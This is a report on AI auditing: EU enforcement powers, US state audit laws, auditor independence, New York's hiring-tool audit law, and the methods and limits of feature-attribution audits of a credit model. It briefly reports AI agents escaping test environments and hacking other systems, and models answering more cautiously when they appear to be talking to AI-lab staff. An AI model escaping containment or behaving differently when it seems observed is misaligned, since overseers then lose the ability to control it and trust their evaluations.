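### The European Commission can test models itself

In the European Union, a public authority can examine a model without waiting for a private auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to a report in The Next Web that month. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

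The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The investigations could show how far the Commission's authority extends. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could have authority over a model on sale but not over the experiment in which it misbehaved.

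These powers don't cover the bank's credit model, because it isn't a general-purpose model. National authorities would enforce the Act's rules for the credit model, and for a bank that authority is usually the financial supervisor. The supervisor has little to enforce yet, because most of those rules are postponed.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
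| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Largest AI developers | Procedures, including how the developer tests its models |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; voluntary | Auditors who want designation | Behaviour or procedures, depending on the auditor's methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration from 2029 | Auditors | Procedures |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; study only | A legislative commission | No audits yet |
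| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Six companies | Behaviour, under the companies' own standards |
| Federal bills | Not enacted | Developers of the most advanced models | Behaviour |
| Commission powers | In force since August | Developers of general-purpose models | Behaviour |

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the White House accord, the audited company hires its own auditor. California lets IVOs accept payment from the companies they assess. These arrangements give auditors a reason to be lenient. If the bank's developer pays a firm $200,000 a year to audit its model, the firm knows it could lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report.

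Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. Illinois also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prohibit a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor can still hope for repeat business.

California's AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating systems they materially helped to build. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if, as an employee of the audited company, they had material responsibility for its subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the audited company until 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits job negotiations with the company only while the person is working on the audit.

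Supporters of private AI audits often compare them with financial audits, which companies also pay for. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms risk their reputations, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The example also weakens the argument, because the risk to Andersen's reputation didn't prevent the bad audits.

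After Enron and similar scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, which inspects the work of accounting firms. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how other industries organise audits, Raji, Xu and colleagues discuss a board like this for AI auditors. California's register is a modest step in this direction. People will be able to use it to complain about auditors, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to inspect auditors' work routinely.

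An oversight board could check whether an auditor's records support its conclusions even if, as one objection goes, there is no agreed standard for a good AI audit. To check a robustness figure, an inspector could ask for the test data and recount the changed decisions. AB 1405 makes this possible by requiring auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely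 that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It's also easier to measure a chimney's emissions a second time than to reassess a company's handling of catastrophic risk. But a second auditor could recheck a credit model by submitting the same applications and comparing the scores. None of the enacted US laws assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund.

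Some evaluators don't charge AI companies for evaluations. METR, for example, is a non-profit that tests advanced models and relies on donations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from companies including OpenAI. Critics can reasonably object that a company could withdraw this support after an unwelcome finding. METR's defenders can reply that the credits only pay for running the company's models, and that without them METR would have to spend donations on services from the company it was evaluating. Illinois doesn't specify whether free credits count as a financial interest, so an evaluator in METR's position would need legal advice before taking on one of the state's mandatory audits.

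### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed instead that outside evaluators work within AI companies. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The arrangement could give them evidence about model behaviour that an auditor visiting once a year would miss.

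The critics Krywko interviewed expect the evaluators to lose their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicts that the evaluators will go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

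Keeping auditors at a distance also has drawbacks. Chiodo himself argues that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. An auditor who interviews the same engineers every week will probably get to know them, wherever the auditor works. Companies could rotate auditors before friendships form, although each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

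Working inside the company might affect an evaluator's measurements. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who uses a staff account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. The evaluator could check for this by repeating some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

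Critics also object that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what evaluators publish. Chiodo considers this fatal to the proposal. Amodei replies that the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

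The credit model shows why that assurance is hard to enforce. Suppose an auditor found that the postcode accounted for a fifth of the applicant's shortfall. The developer could remove this figure from the published report as proprietary information about how its model works. The figure would also embarrass the developer, and readers could not tell whether it was removed to protect proprietary information or to avoid embarrassment.

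In Illinois, a developer that redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the original for at least five years. Keeping the original preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the developer still decides first what the public can read.

### New York City's experience with mandatory audits

New York City has already tried making companies pay for independent audits of AI. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify job candidates who live in the city.

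Unlike the Illinois law, Local Law 144 concerns model behaviour, and the city chose the metric. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The metric also doesn't show why a ratio is low, but an attribution might help explain it.

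For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example if the employer relies on the tool's score alone or gives it more weight than any other criterion. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

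Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools, partly because complaints didn't get through. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. But many candidates would have had no reason to call, because they wouldn't have known that software had rejected them.

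Illinois should find it easier to identify companies that don't comply. From 2027, large AI developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Few companies are big enough for the rule to apply, so officials can compare the list with the audit reports on the companies' websites.

A law requiring audits of credit models would be more like New York's. It would apply to many lenders, many of which buy their models from other companies, and regulators might not know which lenders use a model. Regulators could avoid some of New York's problems by requiring every lender to register its scoring model, even if the lender believes the model is exempt. Regulators would then decide which models need an audit.

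## How would an audit based on feature attributions work?

Suppose a regulator suspects that postcode drives refusals by the bank's home-loan model, and asks an outside auditor to investigate using attributions. The auditor would define the exact question, choose a method and a baseline, sample some applications and compute the attributions. The auditor would then test whether the attributions are faithful and stable, compare the results with a threshold, and report the findings. This example assumes that everyone computes the attributions honestly, although a company could produce misleading ones.

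### Fixing the question

The question "Does postcode drive refusals?" is ambiguous. It could mean that a different postcode would have reversed some refusals, that the postcode contributed a lot to refused applicants' scores, or that the postcode lets race influence the outcome. The auditor has to choose a meaning in advance, because each one needs a different measurement.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor changes the features that may stand in for a protected trait and checks whether the decision changes. The size of the attributions alone was not enough to identify the affected decisions.

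### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an audit, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. SHAP, the common method that European medicines regulators suggest, is a family of techniques for calculating or estimating them. The Shapley value of feature i is:

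φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take baseline values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding i, taken over all orderings.

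Suppose a model computes a risk between 0 and 1 from only income and postcode. With baseline values for both features, the risk is 0.5. Changing only income to the applicant's value raises it to 0.7, changing only the postcode raises it to 0.6, and changing both raises it to 0.9. If income is changed first, it adds 0.2 and the postcode then adds 0.2. If the postcode is changed first, it adds 0.1 and income then adds 0.3. Income's Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.25, and the postcode's is the average of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

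An auditor can't tell from these numbers alone whether the postcode decided the case, because that also depends on the bank's cut-off. If the bank refuses applicants whose risk is above 0.8, a baseline postcode would have lowered her risk to 0.7 and got her the loan. If the cut-off is 0.6, the bank would have refused her with either postcode. The postcode's Shapley value is 0.15 in both cases.

Even a value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Suppose the baseline is an average over many applicants. Half live in areas that add 0.1 to the risk compared with hers, and half live in areas that subtract 0.1. The differences cancel out, so her postcode gets a value of zero, although moving to any of those areas would change her risk.

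Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this problem. For flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only the Shapley values may be no better than random at guessing how the output responds when one feature changes. The theorem concerns the worst case among all models that could have produced those values and doesn't apply to simple linear models. The researchers also found that running the model repeatedly with altered inputs can answer such questions more reliably than attributions can.

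An auditor who wants to know whether the postcode reversed decisions should therefore change the postcode and rerun the model. Attributions are more useful for dividing a score among features, for instance to find the principal reasons for a refusal, and for spotting unexpected features to test directly.

### LIME, integrated gradients and the access they need

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Because LIME chooses the copies at random, two runs on the same application can give different attributions.

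Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline applicant to the real one, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at b + α(x − b)] dα

In this formula, f is the model, x is the applicant, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives an example of why the path matters. A model's output rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 0.993. The slope at the applicant's end of the path is only 0.034, so a method that used only that slope would make the feature seem unimportant. Integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

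| Method | Access | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Black-box | Over a million combinations for 20 features |
| SHAP by sampling | Black-box | Typically 500 model runs per decision |
| TreeSHAP | White-box | Exact and fast, but only for models built from decision trees |
| LIME | Black-box | Typically 5,000 model runs per decision |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | Only for models with gradients, such as neural networks |

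Based on the typical numbers of runs that Rawal and colleagues give, an auditor would need 200,000 runs with SHAP or 2 million with LIME to explain 400 refusals. Either could be impractical if the developer limits queries. If the credit model consists of decision trees, the option that takes the least computation is for the developer to run TreeSHAP itself or let the auditor run it on the developer's premises.

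*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best under all conditions. The auditor should therefore choose a method based on the question and the available access, and explain the choice in the report.

### Choosing the baseline

Shapley values and integrated gradients both explain how the model's output for an applicant differs from its output for a baseline, so the auditor must decide whom to compare the applicant with. If every baseline applicant lived in her postcode, both methods would attribute none of her refusal to the postcode, however much the model relied on it.

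The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, as it did with the two comparisons in the commentary on Regulation B. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated refusals. The researchers first compared each applicant with people in a chosen band of scores, and then only with the people in that band whom the model treated most like the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of applicants, most often from missed payments to the use of revolving credit, such as credit cards. Changing the comparison group affected the attributions more than replacing the trained model with the true model used in the simulation.

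Sarpong and Commey argue that such differences aren't errors, because changing the baseline changes the question. They become a problem when someone fails to state the baseline or presents one answer as the only correct one. For the bank's model, applicants who scored just above the cut-off are a sensible baseline, since comparing her with them shows why she was refused and they weren't. The auditor should choose the baseline before computing any attributions, so that nobody can pick one that makes the postcode look harmless.

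### Sampling applications

A random sample of refusals lets the auditor estimate how common a problem is. Picking only cases that look suspicious may uncover a problem faster, but doesn't show how many applicants it affects.

The auditor can also test pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If one pair in a hundred gets two different decisions, the auditor needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. If it's one pair in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000.

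Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied whether explanations could reduce this number. In their procedure, the auditor submits an application, and the company returns the decision with an explanation. The auditor then either submits another application or stops and reports whether the model is sensitive to the chosen feature. The paper assumes that the company answers truthfully and that the auditor knows what type of model it is.

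The number of queries falls most for linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. For these models, the auditor needs only one query if the company returns an exact counterfactual explanation, which here is the nearest possible application that would get the opposite decision.

To see why, suppose a model adds 3 points for each $1,000 of income, subtracts 4 points for each $1,000 of debt, and ignores a number that represents the postcode. An applicant is 25 points short of the cut-off. The nearest application that reaches it has $3,000 more income and $4,000 less debt, which add 9 and 16 points. The postcode number stays the same, because changing it would take the application further from the original without adding any points. If the postcode had any weight, the nearest application would include a change to it. A feature that stays the same therefore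 has a weight of zero, and the model ignores it for every applicant.

The changes of 3 and 4 also match the sizes of the model's weights, so one exact counterfactual reveals the relative weight of every feature. The developer may well consider this a trade secret. The counterfactual also has to be exact, because if the company returned only a nearby application from its records, the postcode might differ by chance.

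This shortcut doesn't work for a model that uses the postcode for some applicants and not others. For decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, Yadav and colleagues had the company reveal the questions that led to each decision. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, they tested whether a 1,030-node tree was sensitive to the customer's sex. The auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

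Other explanations reduced the number of queries by less. An "anchor", for example, describes a range of applications that nearly all get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors were no more useful than the decisions alone, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model of people's incomes.

These results show only how quickly an auditor can find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all. A regulator that allows the postcode to have a small effect would still have to measure how large that effect is.

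### Testing faithfulness and stability

To test faithfulness, the auditor can replace a feature with its baseline value and compare the actual change in the output with the change that the attribution predicts. In the toy model, income has an attribution of 0.25, but replacing it lowers the risk by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. The postcode has an attribution of 0.15, but replacing it lowers the risk by 0.2. Infidelity is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 0.0025 here. It is above zero even though the Shapley values are exact, because each feature has a larger effect when the other is present, and a single number per feature cannot express that.

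Replacing features can also create implausible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contained no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be erratic. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without the features that an attribution ranks highest and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But an outside auditor could rarely retrain a proprietary model, and the retrained model would not be the one used to refuse the applicant.

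An auditor with white-box access can run a sanity check on an attribution method by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and recomputing the attributions. If the attributions stay much the same, they can't be describing what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey warn that passing this check doesn't make a method informative, and that one that does well on one faithfulness measure can do badly on another. They recommend reporting several measures.

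To test stability, the auditor changes the input slightly and recomputes the attributions. If raising the applicant's income by $10 moves the postcode from the least important feature to the most important, the bank shouldn't base an explanation on either result. The auditor should also rerun LIME or sampled SHAP on the unchanged application to see how much of the variation is random noise. A few trials can't rule out instability on inputs the auditor didn't test, though a certified attribution could.

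### A single score for trust

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combined both kinds of test into one "Trust Score". They trained models on 253 records from Madagascar, each with 83 features such as rainfall and rice production, to sort cases into four levels of malnutrition. They then tested SHAP and LIME on 30 records.

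The robustness score is close to 1 if adding random noise to the input barely changes the explanation. The fidelity score is based on replacing the top features with average values, starting with three features and eventually replacing 82. The Trust Score is the average of the robustness and fidelity scores.

| Model | Method | Robustness | Fidelity (top three features replaced) | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
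| Random forest | SHAP | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.850 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.658 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.694 | 0.839 | 0.729 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.738 | 0.984 | 0.812 |

SHAP was much more stable than LIME on the two tree-based models, random forest and XGBoost, but slightly less stable on the neural network. These robustness figures are useful but come from a small dataset.

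Ralinirina and colleagues calculate fidelity as 1 minus the proportional change in the prediction when the top features are replaced, so a high score means those features matter little. If replacing them cuts a prediction from 0.8 to 0.2, fidelity is 0.25, and if the prediction doesn't change, fidelity is 1. They interpret a high score as a sign that the features matter, which is a serious error.

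This affects their conclusions. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's prediction by 1.6%, while replacing SHAP's changed it by 16%. SHAP had therefore found more influential features, yet LIME got the higher Trust Score. Reversing the fidelity term puts SHAP slightly ahead, with about 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

An auditor could still use the framework with a corrected formula, but should report stability and faithfulness separately. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless, and averaging the two scores could hide this.

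### Correlated features and hidden influence

When features are correlated, it is unclear what "leaving out" a feature means. Suppose a model uses only income, and everyone in a postcode earns the same amount. The predicted risk is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.7 with the applicant's income. One way to calculate Shapley values is to replace the missing features without considering the values of the others. Income then gets the full increase of 0.2, and postcode gets nothing.

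The other way is to estimate the missing features from the known ones. Her postcode reveals her income, so the postcode alone raises the risk to 0.7, and each feature gets 0.1. The first calculation shows which inputs the model uses, and the second shows what information those inputs carry. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the first by default for tables of data, and also discussing the second where features are closely related.

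Neither calculation measures the influence of race if race isn't among the features. Adler and colleagues address this by altering the other features to hide race. For income, their method finds each applicant's rank within her racial group. It then replaces the income of an applicant at the 30th percentile, for example, with the median of all the groups' 30th-percentile incomes. Applicants keep their rank, but income no longer differs between groups.

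Adler and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Using a direct method, they found that race and sex had practically no influence on the predictions. With the indirect method, removing the influence of race changed 8% of the predictions, and removing the influence of sex changed 13%. Even the indirect method may miss some influence, because it alters one feature at a time and a combination of features might still reveal race.

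Correlation can also make a feature look more suspicious than it is. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients assign importance to features that have no relationship with the outcome but help the model interpret another feature. A lender's model might use the postcode to adjust salaries for local living costs. The postcode would then get a high attribution even if people in every area were equally likely to repay. Faithfulness tests wouldn't reveal this, because removing the postcode would make the model less accurate. The auditor would need repayment data to find out what the postcode contributed.

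### Why methods disagree about the same decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were multiple cases in which features that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of German loan applicants.

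In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME ranked home ownership as the most important feature, while SHAP ranked it eleventh of 17. The two methods' top-ten lists still shared eight features. A list of important features may therefore be more reliable than their order, but a lender that has to give an applicant the principal reasons for its decision also needs the order.

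The methods often disagree because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the model's output changes for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP takes the difference between her output and that of a baseline, which may be far from her, and divides it among the features. Sarpong and Commey propose checking first that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way, and then that neither result is distorted by too few samples. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

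Attributions can also change when the developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each retrained model, stable across all of them and free of ties. If two correlated features are about equally important, either is equally likely to rank higher after retraining. An audit might then rank postcode above income in one version of the model and below it in the next.

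The theorem doesn't make the attributions for a single fixed model wrong, and the problem is more serious for some correlated features than for others. In the paper's credit example, 28% of refusal reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, but none did at correlations from 0.5 to 0.7. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which an outside auditor could do only with the developer's help. An easier precaution is to treat near-duplicate features as one group and repeat the audit after each retraining.

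### Working from records alone

Sometimes the auditor can't run the model and has only a record of past applications and decisions. A common workaround is to train a mimic, a second model that imitates the first, and explain the mimic instead. But the mimic can make the same decisions as the original while relying on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, and in 76.8% of cases their three most important features were not all the same.

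Rawal and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated a news organisation's audit of Amazon's product rankings. Their mimics were about equally accurate (69% to 72%), but SHAP gave different explanations for different mimics, so Amazon could have disputed any finding by pointing to another mimic.

An alternative, Rule of Thumb, needs only the records. It hides features at random while learning a contribution for each feature value, so that the contributions add up to a good estimate of the model's output even when some features are hidden. On the Amazon data, it showed that a product's ranking was related both to whether the product was an Amazon brand and to whether Amazon sold it. The explanations of the original audit's mimic had missed the relationship with whether Amazon sold the product.

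The method could suit regulators with limited powers. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU AI Act as letting authorities see a system's outputs on existing data, but not always letting them test it on new inputs. Rule of Thumb can also use information the model never received, so a regulator with data on applicants' race could check whether race helps predict refusals.

But a feature can help predict refusals without causing them. If people in one postcode have low incomes, Rule of Thumb may give the postcode a high score even though the model doesn't use it. That score could justify a demand for black-box access, but on its own it couldn't show that the postcode caused the refusals.

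### Comparing the result with a threshold

Suppose the auditor and the regulator agreed in advance that changing only the postcode should reverse no more than 1% of refusals. The auditor takes 400 random refusals, gives each applicant the postcode of a randomly chosen approved applicant, and finds that six refusals become approvals. That is 1.5%, above the limit, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 3.2%, so the result is inconclusive. If the auditor tested 4,000 refusals and 60 became approvals, the plausible range would be about 1.1% to 1.9%, and the auditor could report that the model exceeded the limit.

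Attributions might show that the reversed refusals mostly involved applicants with short job histories, for whom the postcode made up much of the shortfall. The developer would then know where to look for the cause.

The audit report should include enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies includes the model, the output being explained, the baseline, how missing features are handled, the number of samples and the random seeds. It also includes the result of a sanity check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

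The checklist also covers how the researchers grouped the features. If the bank's model stores each postcode area as a separate yes-or-no feature, the postcode's influence could be split across hundreds of attributions that each look negligible. The auditor would have to treat these features as one before judging how much the postcode mattered.

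## Can an auditor trust explanations that come from the company under audit?

An auditor who runs the bank's model and computes the attributions knows where the numbers came from. Often, though, the developer will want to compute them itself and hand over the results, because it regards the model as a trade secret. It then controls both the model and the explanation, and it benefits if the reasons look harmless. If it reports that late payments explain the applicant's refusal, her complaint probably ends there, whereas it may face a discrimination case if it reports that her postcode does.

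### The company's choice of explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, because a misleading explanation would only waste their time. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who might sue is in an adversarial one. Researchers have repeatedly shown that companies can make explanations misleading.

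A company may not need to lie to mislead an auditor. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so several explanations can be equally defensible. For a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, they report more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant, and the bank's developer finds that she would have got the loan with either two fewer late payments or a different postcode. Both explanations would be true, but the developer has an obvious reason to mention only the late payments.

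A regulator could reduce this discretion by prescribing the attribution method and the baseline, but the developer would still choose the model. That choice also affects the reasons the developer reports, because models that make the same decisions can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues point out that an outside examiner would struggle to argue that the developer should have picked a different model that was about equally accurate.

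The applicant is in a weaker position than the auditor. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes advice on how to get a better decision next time from information that helps someone contest the decision already made. To contest her refusal, the applicant has to argue that the bank misjudged her and that she would have repaid the loan. The paper finds counterfactual explanations, LIME and anchors of limited value for this. If the bank tells her that two fewer late payments would have changed the result, she learns what to do in future but little about whether the bank was wrong.

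### Checking explanations against decisions

Outsiders might still hope to catch a false explanation by comparing it with the model's other decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out when this is possible. Their auditor has only a random collection of cases, each with the model's decision and the company's explanation, and can't see the model or choose which cases to submit. A regulator could obtain such a collection from the bank's files, and a consumer group could try to build one from applicants' letters.

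In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that should give the same decisions as the model f inside that region. Suppose the developer explains the refusal by saying that the model refuses people who earn between $30,000 and $50,000 and have at least two late payments. Then R is everyone who fits that description, and g is "refuse".

The local loss measures how often the rule is wrong within its region:

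Local loss at x = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

Here x is the applicant whose decision the company explained, and x′ is another applicant drawn at random. If the auditor finds 200 other people in the region and the model approved 10 of them, the estimated local loss is 5%.

The auditor also needs a figure for the company's explanations as a whole. An average would hide an important difference. An average loss of 5% could mean that every explanation is wrong about 5% of the people in its region, or that one explanation in 20 is wrong about everybody. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore have the auditor set a limit, γ, on the acceptable local loss, and define the explainability loss as the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

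Explainability loss = Pr[ local loss at x ≥ γ ]

If the limit were 10%, an explainability loss of 3% would mean that three in a hundred applicants received an explanation that was wrong for at least a tenth of its region.

Finally, the locality, λ, is the smallest share of all applicants that any region contains. Despite the name, a high locality means that the regions are large. A company could get a perfect local loss by shrinking each region until it contained only the applicant, but the explanation would then just restate the decision.

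### How many cases the auditor needs

To test a rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region, and small regions contain very few. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this is a real barrier. Their lower bound concerns an auditor who has no more than this number of cases:

n = c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

The symbols c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of the margins of error for the limit γ and the final estimate. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will fall outside those margins at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the number of cases the auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles that number.

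An auditor cannot get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions that each contain only a few cases. The proof constructs models for which a few cases per region give no information about whether the explanations are good.

For the upper bound, the researchers describe an auditing method that works if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the cases into two groups, takes each explanation from one group, and checks its rule against the people from the other group who fall into its region. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this needs about

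1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the margin for the limit and ε₂ the margin for the final estimate. Suppose the limit is 10%, the auditor wants to distinguish local losses of 9% from losses of 11% (ε₁ = 0.1), and the final estimate may be off by one percentage point (ε₂ = 0.01). If every region held at least a tenth of all applicants, the formula would give about 110,000 cases, which a large bank might have. If the smallest region held one applicant in a million, it would give about 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

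An explanation can easily apply to a region too small for an auditor to test with random cases. Suppose a credit model has 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and the explanation's region covers half the range of each one. If incomes run from zero to $200,000, the region includes a span of $100,000. Even with ranges this wide, the chance that a random applicant falls within all 20 is ½ multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one in a million. An auditor with 10,000 random cases would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one other person in the region. To find 100, the auditor would need about 105 million cases.

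The share of applicants in the region depends on the number of features and the region's width. With five features instead of 20, the same kind of region would hold one applicant in 32, so 10,000 cases would include about 300 people to test the rule on. If the region covered 90% of each of the 20 ranges, it would hold about 12% of applicants. Real features are also correlated. For example, people with high incomes tend to have larger savings, so a real region may hold many more people than calculated here.

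An honest company can't always solve the problem by choosing larger regions, so a tiny region is not evidence of bad faith. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that draws a straight boundary within a ball around the point either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a region that holds at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

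These are worst-case results. The lower bound shows that the audit will fail for some model, but not necessarily the bank's, and its constants are loose enough that the guaranteed minimum can be far below 1/λ. But an auditor who can't see the model can't tell whether it is one of the difficult ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them.

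### What the theorem leaves out

The framework doesn't cover SHAP or other methods based on Shapley values, because they give each feature a number without stating a region or a rule. If the developer reports that the postcode contributed 0.15 to the applicant's risk, the auditor has no prediction about other applicants to compare with the bank's decisions. LIME fits the framework better, but its region is only implicit, so the auditor would have to ask the developer to state it.

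Anchors are the most promising case because each explanation includes the region where it applies, and the method is designed to make that region large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features. Anchors for a simple scorecard with six inputs might be auditable, but those for a model with hundreds of inputs from a credit bureau probably wouldn't be.

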